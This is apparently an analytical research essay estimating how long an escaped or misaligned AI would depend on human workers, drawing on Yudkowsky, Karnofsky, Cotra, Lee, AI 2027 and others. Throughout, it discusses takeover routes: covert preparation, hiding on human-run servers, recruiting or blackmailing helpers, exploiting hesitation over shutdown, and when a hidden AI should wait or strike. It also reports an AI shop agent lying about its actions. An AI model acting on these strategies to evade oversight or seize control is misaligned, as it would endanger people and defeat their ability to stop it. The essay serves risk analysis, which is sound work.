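Cotra thinks adequacy may go unnoticed when it arrives, because nobody would hand an industry over to machines that could barely run it. Supremacy would be easier to see. By then, she writes, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

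### A date is not a duration

Like Dalrymple's figures, Cotra's and Lee's forecasts are measured from when they were made, not from an escape. Under these forecasts, the time an escaped AI would need people is therefore the forecast period minus the time that passes before it escapes.

| AI escapes at the start of | Years until 2036, Cotra's "more likely than not" date | Years until 2076, Lee's median |
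|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9 | 49 |
| 2030 | 6 | 46 |
| 2035 | 1 | 41 |
| 2040 | Already self-sufficient | 36 |

Cotra's column gives upper limits for her view, because a date by which something is more likely than not falls after her median.

The table also leaves out any effect of the escape. People who discovered an escaped AI might cut back on building robots and automating fabs, which would delay self-sufficiency. If they stopped altogether, the calendar forecasts would no longer apply, and the AI would have to build more robots itself, using whatever robots it controlled.

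How long an escaped AI needed people would depend heavily on how many robots it started with. If its stock of robots doubled every year, an AI that escaped with 10,000 capable robots would need people for ten years, until it had 10 million. One that escaped with 2.5 million would need people for two years. Denain and Rivière's scenario suggests that companies could be making 2.5 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The robots' owners could still switch them off unless the AI had found a way to prevent this.

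## Why do some expect the process to take days or weeks?

Some writers expect a far more capable AI to skip humanoid robots, which are slow to multiply because each one needs gears, motors and chips from many factories. It would instead invent machines about the size of bacteria that copy themselves from common materials, then use them to build whatever else it needed, including computers and power supplies. This idea is usually called molecular nanotechnology, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised it in the 1980s. An AI with such machines would no longer depend on power-station crews or chip factories.

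### The argument step by step

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long defended this route, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and more briefly in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds a period of secret preparation followed by an open strike.

1. The AI improves itself until it is far more capable than people. Estimates of the time this takes range from days, in some of the scenarios Byrnes discusses, to three years in the story that Yudkowsky later published with Nate Soares.
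2. The AI makes a long-term plan and hides it so that nobody shuts it down. Bostrom calls this covert preparation and gives it no fixed length.
3. It designs tiny self-copying machines by calculation.
4. Commercial laboratories make the first components to order, and a person who does not know that an AI is involved puts them together.
5. The crude first machines build better ones, which build better ones again. Yudkowsky's 2008 estimate for everything from the design to this point is about a week.
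6. The finished machines multiply, using sunlight and the elements in air. Their number might double every hour.
7. The AI acts openly, in what Bostrom calls overt implementation. By then nobody can stop it, and in Yudkowsky's version everyone may die almost at once.

Yudkowsky based his one-week timeline on an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, which would give it about 19,000 years of thinking in that time. The AI would spend most of the week waiting for laboratories and couriers, though he suggested it could pay for faster delivery. He said he was imagining all this and expected a smarter mind to find something better. A forum user who quoted the passage in *Here is an example of a way that something could kill everyone* warned that technology executives and policymakers would find it bizarre.

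Yudkowsky's week starts when the AI can first solve the protein folding problem, which means predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely did this in 2020. *AGI Ruin* teases the critics who once doubted that even a superintelligence could do it without planet-sized computers. They were wrong, but no nanotechnology followed, so predicting shapes was not the only hard part. Yudkowsky's estimate could still be right, because he assumed a general mind and AlphaFold is a specialised program, but nobody can now say which ability would start the week.

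If the AI did all its planning on its developer's computers and escaped only to place the first order, the window would be about a week, shorter than the nine days OpenAI took to discover its role in the Hugging Face attack. Bostrom's AI might leave earlier. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, it pretends to be nice while it prepares covertly, and escapes from human control if necessary. If it escaped during this preparation, the window would include the rest of the preparation, which could last much longer than the final week.

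Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives no timetable. *Contra EY*, a reply to it, points out that he only implies that events would move too fast for people to stop them. He calls his nanotechnology example a "lower bound" on what a powerful intelligence could do, so finding a flaw in it would not reassure him, because a smarter mind might have a better plan. That is a fair answer to objections about the details, but the example supports a claim about speed only if the plan it describes would be quick. If that plan would take ten years, the case for a faster one has to rest on something else.

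### A slower timetable in the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, contains a fictional account of a takeover by an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives the order of events.

| Time in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| One night | Sable runs for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs and begins to plan for more freedom |
| Days later | Its developer releases it to companies; copies then steal its weights and run them on 2,000 GPUs elsewhere |
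| The next two months | Copies quietly collect money, human helpers and access to robots and laboratories |
| Three months after that | Sable concentrates on sabotaging rival AIs, and later causes a pandemic |
| The next two and a half years | Robots replace the workers who die |
| About three years after it left the laboratory | Sable learns to redesign itself and rapidly becomes a superintelligence |
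| About a week later | It has its first tiny factories; later ones may double every hour |

In the best-known recent version of the argument for a fast process, an AI called Sable relies on human industry for about three years, and only the last step takes a week. Sable is slow because it has its own alignment problem. Training a smarter successor in the usual way would change the successor's goals, and Sable is not clever enough at first to redesign itself by hand. A real AI might face the same obstacle, which would be a reason to expect it to depend on humans for longer even if nanotechnology turned out to be easy.

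Yudkowsky and Soares do not regard the three years in their story as a forecast. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, in the book's online supplement, says they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They think it entirely plausible that the story could have gone straight from the overnight run to superintelligence. *Why did you pick this setup?* adds that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong. Their view is therefore compatible with a window of weeks or of several years, and the story is not evidence for one over the other.

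Earlier versions of the scenario involved less preparation. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical review, quotes one in which the superintelligence skips making money and starts work on its molecules immediately, whereas Sable first spends months on money and helpers.

In the supplement's *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI would not have to be independent at first, because it could "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had something better. It could run on existing computers, use existing robots to build better robot factories, and have existing laboratories make its first biological tools. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, so a developer's computers may already run the AI equivalent of a small nation's population.

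This is a good answer to the claim that an escaped AI must build its own industry before it can become dangerous, but it holds only while nobody cuts the AI off. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humans started naked on the savannah and still built a technological civilisation, so a superintelligence starting from modern industry should find it easier. But humans took tens of thousands of years, so their history is evidence that this is possible but is little guide to how long a faster mind would need.

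### Could more thinking replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of the usual objection, which is that inventing things takes experiments. Their example in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* is a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

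The same reasoning applies to any project. Suppose it would take people a time *T*, and a fraction *w* of that goes on waiting for physical events that thinking cannot hurry. An AI that thinks *s* times faster needs

*T* × [*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*].

However fast the AI works, the project cannot take less time than the unavoidable waiting it involves. If people would need 30 years to invent a self-copying machine, and a tenth of that was unavoidable waiting, the AI would need at least three years. If 1% was waiting, it would need nearly four months. It could finish in a week only if waiting made up less than about 0.06% of the human total. The 30 years is only an illustration, but a longer human timetable would make the required percentage smaller.

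Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI could also shorten the waiting. It might realise that old data already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test. It could run many tests at once and separate the results later, build devices that do experiments faster, or make one machine that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

The historical examples cited for a timeline of days or weeks support it only up to a point. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its 15-year plan, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. So removing a bottleneck can speed up research enormously, but this speedup came only after more than a decade of work.

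Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but astronomers did not carry out its famous test, photographing stars during an eclipse, until 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait delayed nothing, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured earlier. This is a good example of getting more out of old data. But unlike a theory of gravity, which can be right or wrong as a whole, a machine with thousands of parts can fail because of any one of them.

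Space probes are a closer comparison. Engineers cannot easily repair a probe after launch, so they think very hard beforehand, and complicated machines often work on first use in space. The engineers also spend years testing the parts on the ground.

#### How far does simulation go?

An AI could do some of its testing on a computer. *AGI Ruin* begins its argument with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go is unusually well suited to this kind of testing because its rules are exact and a computer can play the real game millions of times.

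Computers can only approximate the behaviour of most molecules, because exact calculations are impractical for all but small ones. Widely used approximations are inaccurate for the weak attractions between neighbouring surfaces unless researchers add corrections, and those attractions matter a great deal in a machine so small that most of its atoms are at or near a surface. A superintelligence would probably find better approximations, but it would still need measurements to learn where they are wrong.

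AlphaFold got round this problem by learning from protein structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. Nobody has a similar collection for artificial self-copying machines. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues more generally that nothing gets good at most tasks without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. Methods that learn more from each example don't help with tasks that have no examples.

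Yudkowsky partly agrees, writing in *AGI Ruin* that nobody could train an AI to build nanotechnology through a million failed attempts, because each attempt would cost too much. An AI that succeeded would have to apply skills learned on other tasks. He thinks a sufficiently general mind would do this, as humans do when they build things their ancestors never needed. His critics doubt that those skills would be enough without trial and error. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that, even if self-copying nanobots are possible, creating them would take focused physical research in leading laboratories run by people.

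Much of this disagreement is about how many rounds of physical work must happen one after another. Suppose ordering, delivering, assembling and testing a set of parts takes three days. A week leaves time for two rounds, so Yudkowsky's estimate allows for hardly any failures. Fifty rounds would take five months, and 500 would take about four years. Running tests in parallel would reduce the number of rounds, but only if the AI knew in advance which alternatives to try. Once the first crude machine worked, the AI could send it instructions directly, and progress might become much faster. The early rounds, which need human labor, would take most of the time.

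### What do bacteria prove?

Some people call the idea of a nanofactory pseudoscience because nobody has seen one. In an earlier essay, *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, Yudkowsky imagines Drexler replying that his designs follow from standard physics, so a critic who says they cannot work is proposing new physics.

Two more specific objections are usually known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A tool for placing single atoms would itself be made of atoms, so it might be too bulky to reach the right spot, and the atom might stick to it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which defends the technology, answers both by pointing to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins. Ribosomes assemble precise molecules without either problem, so a machine can make a product that is precise to the atom without holding atoms one by one.

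Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader version of this argument in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. They call nature an "existence proof" because almost identical ribosomes help build everything from bacteria to porcupines. Cells can also use proteins to make harder materials, such as bone.

Biology proves that very small machines can copy themselves with cheap energy and ordinary materials, but not that the stronger, diamond-like machines in *AGI Ruin* could do the same. It also doesn't show how quickly anyone could design an equivalent of today's bacteria, since those took billions of years to evolve.

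An AI also can't run on bacteria. To replace human industry, its machines would have to build computers and power supplies as well as more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar similarly require machines complex enough to make the machines that make everything in a modern economy. An AI that could engineer a disease but not such machines could kill a great many people, but it would then lose the workers who kept its electricity on.

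### How fast could small machines multiply?

Small things can build copies of themselves faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area relative to their weight and so take in materials faster. Davidson and Hadshar use living things to guess how fast this copying could get. Some bacteria double their numbers in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days in ideal conditions. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks.

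Even with doubling times this short, growth from a small start takes a while. Growing from one gram to a million tonnes, roughly the weight of 14 million humanoid robots, takes 40 doublings. Starting from a tonne, it takes 20.

| Doubling time | Comparison | From 1 gram to 1 million tonnes | From 1 tonne to 1 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Fastest machines in Yudkowsky and Soares's story | 40 hours | 20 hours |
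| 3 hours | Some bacteria | 5 days | 2.5 days |
| 3 days | Fruit flies | 4 months | 2 months |
| 6 weeks | Rats | 4.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | Early robots, in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate | 40 years | 20 years |

Davidson and Hadshar write only "hours" and "days", so the figures of three hours and three days are examples. All the totals assume that the machines never run short of energy or raw materials, as fly populations do outside a laboratory. A takeover within weeks would therefore need machines that multiply about as fast as bacteria. If they multiplied only as fast as rats, an AI starting with a few grams of them would have little advantage over one that began with a large stock of robots.

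Davidson and Hadshar also put these speeds at the end of a long process. In their account, AI first directs human workers, then runs factories full of robots, and only later builds at the scale of molecules. They warn that some technologies may have to wait until researchers have more physical infrastructure for their experiments. But they allow that AI might invent advanced nanotechnology without an industrial explosion first, in which case growth could be much faster from the beginning.

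### How long would the invention take?

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate this. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that researchers have studied how capable AI might become but have mostly ignored how hard particular technologies are to develop. It calls the comparison with fruit flies weak evidence by itself, because nobody knows whether it applies to AI. It proposes defining a technology exactly, stating what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it.

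Epoch AI found only one public example of such work. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and calculated that the system could double in weeks. His result is useful for understanding energy, but it assumes that the robots already exist.

Epoch AI also defends this kind of exploratory engineering with two successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they worked. Both technologies still took decades to build, though with far fewer researchers than a large population of AIs would supply.

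Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology "a year or two into this process", counting from when that population exists. In their conversation, Cotra and Lee disagreed about how fast systems far more intelligent than top human experts could discover radically new technology. Cotra finds it hard to give the nanotechnology route a very low probability. She can imagine superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research that eventually produces small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. People would still do some of the work in this scenario, so the AI would depend on them for as long as the research lasted.

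Lee doesn't rule the route out, and he thinks enough smart AI would probably find a way. But he suspects it would need a new kind of technology that could take decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Likewise, nobody knows how to manufacture a hand that heals after a cut.

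Neither of them offers a calculation, and neither does Yudkowsky for his estimate of a week. In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book lists whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity as one of three questions the book does not settle. Cotra's caution seems most defensible, because the published arguments are too weak to support a confident forecast of weeks, and nobody has done the engineering work that would justify dismissing one.

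### Would the AI be alone?

In Bostrom's sequence, the AI achieves its goals provided that it has no intellectual peers and people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. Economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that any single AI would be so far ahead. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

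Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that secretly uses its tools to improve those same tools until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse in 1968, along with video conferencing and linked text. Engelbart understood before almost anyone else that computers could help people build better computer tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without dominating any industry. Hanson argued that this happened because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

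Yudkowsky answered that human brains did take over the world, and that the important difference is how directly a process feeds its results back into itself. Engelbart's tools helped his team but did not change their brains. An AI that improved its own intelligence would also become better at making further improvements.

An AI could also reduce Hanson's problem by copying itself, since a million copies could form a community of their own. But the copies would have the same blind spots, and many of the small insights behind a physical tool come from people using it in different places. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger for nanotechnology than for software, which the copies could test on the computers they already had.

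Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to transform the world over years. He predicts that the world economy will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. By the time any AI could invent self-copying machines, he thinks, slightly weaker AIs would be widespread, and people trying to stop the stronger one could use them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, applies the same reasoning to biological attack in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a well-known takeover scenario. He thinks such an attack is far from certain to work if defenders have also gained several years' worth of powerful new technology. This depends on defenders deploying the technology in time and on their own AIs being trustworthy.

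Even with fast technology, an AI might not strike quickly. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that writers on AI risk concentrate on sudden catastrophes and overlook that an immortal machine would lose very little by waiting. Such an AI might stay hidden on human-run computers for years after its escape, and the people maintaining them could remove it during that time if they knew it was there.

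## Could humans lose control while the AI still needs them?

An AI that hides on human-run computers needs the people who maintain them, but that doesn't give those people the power to stop it. Governments depend on their citizens' work too, and unpopular ones have lasted for decades because most people kept working. Refusing to work defeats a ruler only if enough people refuse at the same time. The people maintaining the AI's computers would also have to know whom they were working for, and an AI could hide that more easily than a government can.

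### Who would work for an AI?

In a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky lists ways AIs might recruit people, including manipulation, deception, blackmail and honest promises that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will reward their helpers. Paying wages is simpler than any of these, and a few AI agents did so in 2026.

The clearest cases of AI agents hiring people come from Andon Labs, a company that lets them run small businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports the company's account of how the agents hired staff. An agent running a café advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and offered one the job. Luna, an agent in charge of a San Francisco shop, hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

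Luna has been a poor manager. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts and kept the job until Andon Labs staff told Luna to look up the policy. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans carried it out. The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to about $61,000 in five months. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Many mistakes like these would likely expose an AI that was trying to stay hidden.

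RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people for single jobs by posting listings directly, without a person filling in a form. One agent that was helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. But most of the site's customers seem to be human. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) cites an MIT researcher's count of 779 listings, of which 676 were labelled as coming from a human and 72 from an agent or bot. These labels can't be checked against the public data. In October a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the site hired somebody to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job".

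Little work may have come of the early listings on RentAHuman. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Of the 37 marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. A journalist who tried the site that month earned nothing in two days, according to the headline of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The 303 listings had still drawn nearly 51,000 applications, even though the median pay on offer was only $25 per worker.

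The applicants could not reliably tell who was hiring them. Software had posted 99 of the listings through channels meant for programs and agents, although a person may have been behind any of them. The site's data described all 99 posters as human. An AI that needed a courier or an electrician might therefore hire one without an elaborate lie, because the worker would know the task but not its purpose.

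Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules on the listings. The rules flagged 52 listings with only one mistake, so a site could easily block crude requests, such as requests for fraudulent accounts. If an AI paid somebody to replace a fan in a rented server room, the listing would contain far fewer signs of misuse for the rules to detect.

Threatening people would be riskier for an AI than paying them, since a blackmail victim has a reason to go to the police. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might threaten a few people in key positions, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. Other people might knowingly and willingly help an AI. A few such allies could be more useful to it than thousands of couriers, because they could rent servers and buy buildings in their own names.

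### How many workers would it need?

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, and she argues that it matters a great deal whether that number falls to a million or to a thousand. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI might find enough workers among people it could coerce and people who would gladly side with it.

In their conversation, Cotra and Lee considered an AI population that has millions of robots but still needs people for the odd jobs that robots can't do. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thought not, and pointed to work such as logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and crawling under buildings to connect it. These jobs are spread around the world, so the workers cannot all live in one place. Lee wasn't sure whether the AIs would need millions of people or hundreds of millions.

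A rough calculation supports him. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or about 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A thousand workers could therefore staff about 240 posts, fewer than the number of power plants that shut down in the 2003 blackout.

| Workers the AI needs | Posts they could cover day and night | Share of the world's 5 billion people of working age |
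|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 12 million | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 240,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,400 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 1 in 5 million |

Lee's argument is strongest for an AI that tries to keep growing, because growth takes mines, chip factories and the whole supply chain between them. An AI that only tried to last a few years could manage with far fewer people. A few hundred might be enough to run one data centre next to a dam, with spare chips in a warehouse. But one data centre would be easy to find and destroy, so the AI would probably survive only while nobody was looking for it.

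The last column of the table shows how hard it would be to defeat an AI by refusing to work for it. If the AI needed a million workers and anyone able-bodied could do the work, 4,999 out of every 5,000 able-bodied people would have to refuse. Laws and police could reduce the supply of workers much further, but only where a government knew about the AI and wanted to stop it.

Specialists would have much more power than untrained workers if they refused to work. Suppose only 5,000 engineers knew how to keep the most advanced chip factories running. If they all walked out, the AI could not replace them with millions of untrained volunteers. How vulnerable the AI is to a walkout therefore depends on how many of its jobs need an expert, and it could reduce that number without robots.

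### What if the AI told the workers what to do?

Davidson and Hadshar expect a stage of *AI-directed human labour* before robots replace people. Workers would carry cameras and microphones, perhaps just their phones, and an AI would watch and advise them as they worked. It would also look for better ways to run the whole factory and coordinate large groups on complicated projects. This needs cleverer software but no new machines, so it could spread quite quickly if workers and regulators accepted it.

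They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, and they get there by multiplying three factors.

| Factor | Rise in output | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | The top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
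| More manual workers | About 2 times | Many office workers, no longer needed there, move to manual work |

The product is 12, which they round down to 10. They say they are uncertain about all three numbers, and the estimate may be too high for two reasons. A top firm may owe its lead partly to better machines or a better product, and an AI that gave good advice would supply only better management. The best firms may also employ more of the best workers, in which case multiplying the first two factors counts the same advantage twice.

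The third factor, doubling the workforce, would less than double output because twice as many workers would have to share the existing machines. If output depended equally on labour and machinery, it would rise by only about 41% (√2 ≈ 1.41). With the first two factors unchanged, all three together would multiply output by about 8.5.

Only the first two factors would reduce the number of people an AI needs for a given amount of work. Together they would cut it to a sixth, from 50 million workers to about 8 million, which is still far too many for a secret workforce.

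The effect on skill could matter more. If an AI can talk a beginner through a repair, it no longer needs an expert, and a refusal by the engineers in the example above would matter much less. But the AI would have to know how to do the job, which is hardest where much of the knowledge is difficult to put into words, as in chip factories. Beginners guided by an AI could probably repair cooling fans long before they could repair lithography machines.

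Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything. He doesn't think people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't. But many might accept it if it grew out of ordinary jobs. Delivery drivers already follow instructions from an app, and a builder whose earpiece made the work easier would have little reason to ask whether the AI had aims of its own.

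### Could AIs without bodies defeat everyone?

Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat all of humanity even if they were no cleverer than people and had no bodies. His case rests on numbers. Training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that has just trained one can run a huge number of copies. He assumes that training the first AI able to do any intellectual job takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training would then be enough for

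10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work by one copy. That is about 317 million years, so the developer could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. It would be as if about 6% of the world's working-age population had joined one organisation. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each.

A reader objected that the developer might have spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that such a success would soon attract more money, which seems right. The bigger limitation is that the developer owns these computers. An AI that escaped to a few rented servers would not have 300 million copies of itself, so the argument applies mainly to AIs that companies run in huge numbers and that turn out to share a hostile aim.

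Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run few AIs. A single escaped AI would then have little competition for the world's computers and could multiply by hacking or renting them. But this requires powerful chips to be plentiful and easy to get, and in 2026 they are neither.

He accepts that people could switch AIs off, because most servers are in a few places. If everyone realised what was happening, they could attack those places or cut the power. The AIs in his scenario would therefore need at least one headquarters where they could safely run servers and build military equipment. Human allies would own it on paper, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise the danger. Eventually the site might have enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

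That comparison also shows a weakness in the plan. Other countries can refuse to trade with a state they dare not invade, and they could do the same to an AI headquarters that still bought its chips and machine parts from outside. Even if the AI were safe from attack, it could run short of parts a few years later unless it could also threaten its suppliers or had allies willing to smuggle.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would cooperate with one another. When a reader asked why they would, he said there was no clear answer, but that AIs developed by very similar methods might well have similar goals. Another reader thought people would unite against the AIs more readily than they do in a civil war, since almost everyone would lose if the AIs won. This is a fair point about motives, but people would still have to agree that the threat was real, and Karnofsky expects its full scale to remain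 ambiguous.

### Would people be willing to pull the plug?

A shutdown would hurt people as well as the AI, and the harm to people depends partly on how precisely responders can locate the AI. If they knew which building it was in, they could cut the power there and inconvenience the building's other customers. If they knew only which cloud company it used, they might have to cut off service to thousands of businesses. If they knew only that it was somewhere in the country, the remaining option would be to black out the grid, which would endanger people within hours.

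Shutting down computers to stop an escaped AI would also cause more disruption as people handed more work to AI. A faulty software update in 2024 caused chaos even though nobody was trying to keep the computers off. Responders to an escape would have to keep machines off until they had searched them.

Even so, a shutdown could be worth its cost at quite low levels of risk. Let *p* be the chance that the AI will take over if nobody acts, *H* the harm of a takeover and *C* the cost of a shutdown that would prevent it. The shutdown is worthwhile if

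*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown costs 5% of a year's world output and that people would give up 100 years' output to avoid a takeover. The shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance of a takeover is above 0.05 / 100, or 1 in 2,000. If five governments had to act together and each of the other four had a 70% chance of joining, a government that acted would have only a 24% chance of success (0.7⁴). Its threshold would rise to about 1 in 500, which is still low.

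Governments might hesitate anyway. An official who orders a blackout must justify it immediately, and if it works, nobody will see the takeover it prevented. Governments may also disagree about whether *p* is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, and each might hope that the others will bear the losses. An AI could exploit this hesitation by doing nothing alarming and being useful to whoever had to decide.

Once a shutdown began, the side that could manage longer without the other would have the advantage. Today people clearly have it, since an unprepared AI would run out of power within days. But suppose an AI had two months of fuel at its site, while a city could last only two weeks without its AI-run water system. The AI could then make demands, even though it would eventually need people to refill its tanks.

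Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people who hand tasks to AI do not lose control as long as they keep the right to decide and have something to replace the AI with. A water company that still employs people who can work the valves by hand can switch off its AI and keep the water running, but a company that dismissed those workers five years ago may not be able to, even if its contract gives it the right to switch the AI off.

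### Would people attack an AI that was preparing?

An AI preparing to do without people would need power stations, factories and robots, which are hard to hide. Governments could destroy them half-built, and the AI would then have revealed itself while still depending on people. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could secretly build its own industry somewhere remote, and it is the main argument that the AI's need for people would restrain it.

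The argument does not rule out the scenario in *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, because people do the building. Cotra cites it as an example of a misaligned AI manipulating people into providing what it needs. In the worse of its two endings, staff at the leading American developer find signs in autumn 2027 that their newest AI is misaligned. A committee of company and government officials votes to keep using it because a Chinese competitor is only months behind. The AI then designs a successor that is loyal to it.

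During 2028 and 2029 the government gives the successor AI special economic zones, where people and then robots build factories that make more robots. Everyone can see the factories, and officials welcome them as a source of wealth and military strength. In mid-2030, when there are enough robots to run the economy, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The AI in this story does not need to escape. It depends on human workers for more than two years, and people could physically switch it off, but the only people able to do so believe they need it to stay ahead of China. On this account, humans are losing practical control by the end of 2027, long before the AI could survive without them.

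The physical build-up in the story is very fast. The earlier calculation of robot growth reached 10 million robots in about two years only on its most optimistic assumptions. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their predictions for 2025, they found that AI had progressed more slowly than in the story. That grading covers the early part of the story, on what AI systems can do, and does not test the assumption that a country could build a self-running economy in two to three years. A slower build-up would give people more time to notice that something was wrong, but also more time to become dependent on the AI.

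The least plausible part of the story may be that so few people object. Factories making robots for the army would worry rival governments even if nobody suspected the AI, and a rival might attack them for that reason alone. The scenario addresses this by having the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal in 2029. A reader who finds that deal unlikely also has reason to doubt the date that follows from it.

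### Would a patient AI wait for decades?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in IAI that an immortal AI would lose little by waiting. He thinks it could spend decades earning trust and working its way into power grids, banks, hospitals and the advice that governments rely on. People would welcome this because it was convenient. By the time the AI acted openly, they would have forgotten how to manage without it and would hardly be able to resist.

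Even an AI that does not age can be discovered, replaced by its owner with a newer model, or overtaken by a rival AI. If the chance that at least one of these happens is a constant *h* each year, the chance that the AI is still in a position to act after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

| Risk each year | Still able to act after 10 years | Still able to act after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
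| 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% |

At present, the risk to a hidden AI from newer models alone must be well above 10% a year. Developers release stronger models every few months, so an AI that went into hiding with 2026 abilities would be badly outclassed within a few years. It could keep up only by improving itself, which uses scarce chips and makes it easier to notice, or by influencing the training of its successors.

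The AI would also have to weigh this risk against what it gained by waiting. If its chance of winning is *p* now and would be *p*′ next year, waiting is better only when

(1 − *h*) × *p*′ > *p*.

Suppose an AI faces a 10% risk each year of being stopped. If it has a 50% chance of winning now, it should wait if a year would raise that chance above about 56%. If it has a 90% chance, it should act now, because even if waiting a year made victory certain, the risk of being stopped first would leave its overall chance at 90%. An AI therefore has good reason to wait while it is weak, and less reason as it grows stronger. Waiting for decades makes sense only if its prospects improve very slowly and it faces almost no threats.

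In Yampolskiy's own scenario, the AI might face little threat. Owners and customers would be eager to protect an AI that ran half the economy, and it might be well placed to hold back any competitor. It would then have little need to strike, since people would already be doing most of what it wanted. People could lose the practical ability to remove it partway through those decades, without any notable event, while they were still repairing its servers.

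## Which human responses could be finished in time?

A response to an escape takes time to decide on, *D*, and time to carry out, *E*. The time that responders would have to spare is

*S* = *W* − *L* − *D* − *E*,

where, as before, *W* is the window and *L* the detection lag.

Three windows of two weeks, one year and eight years cover much of the range discussed so far. The two-week window is Yudkowsky's one-week estimate plus time for some preparation outside the laboratory. The one-year window is a middle case. The eight-year window runs from an escape at the start of 2028 to the date by which Cotra considers self-sufficiency "more likely than not", and it assumes that people could stop the AI until then.

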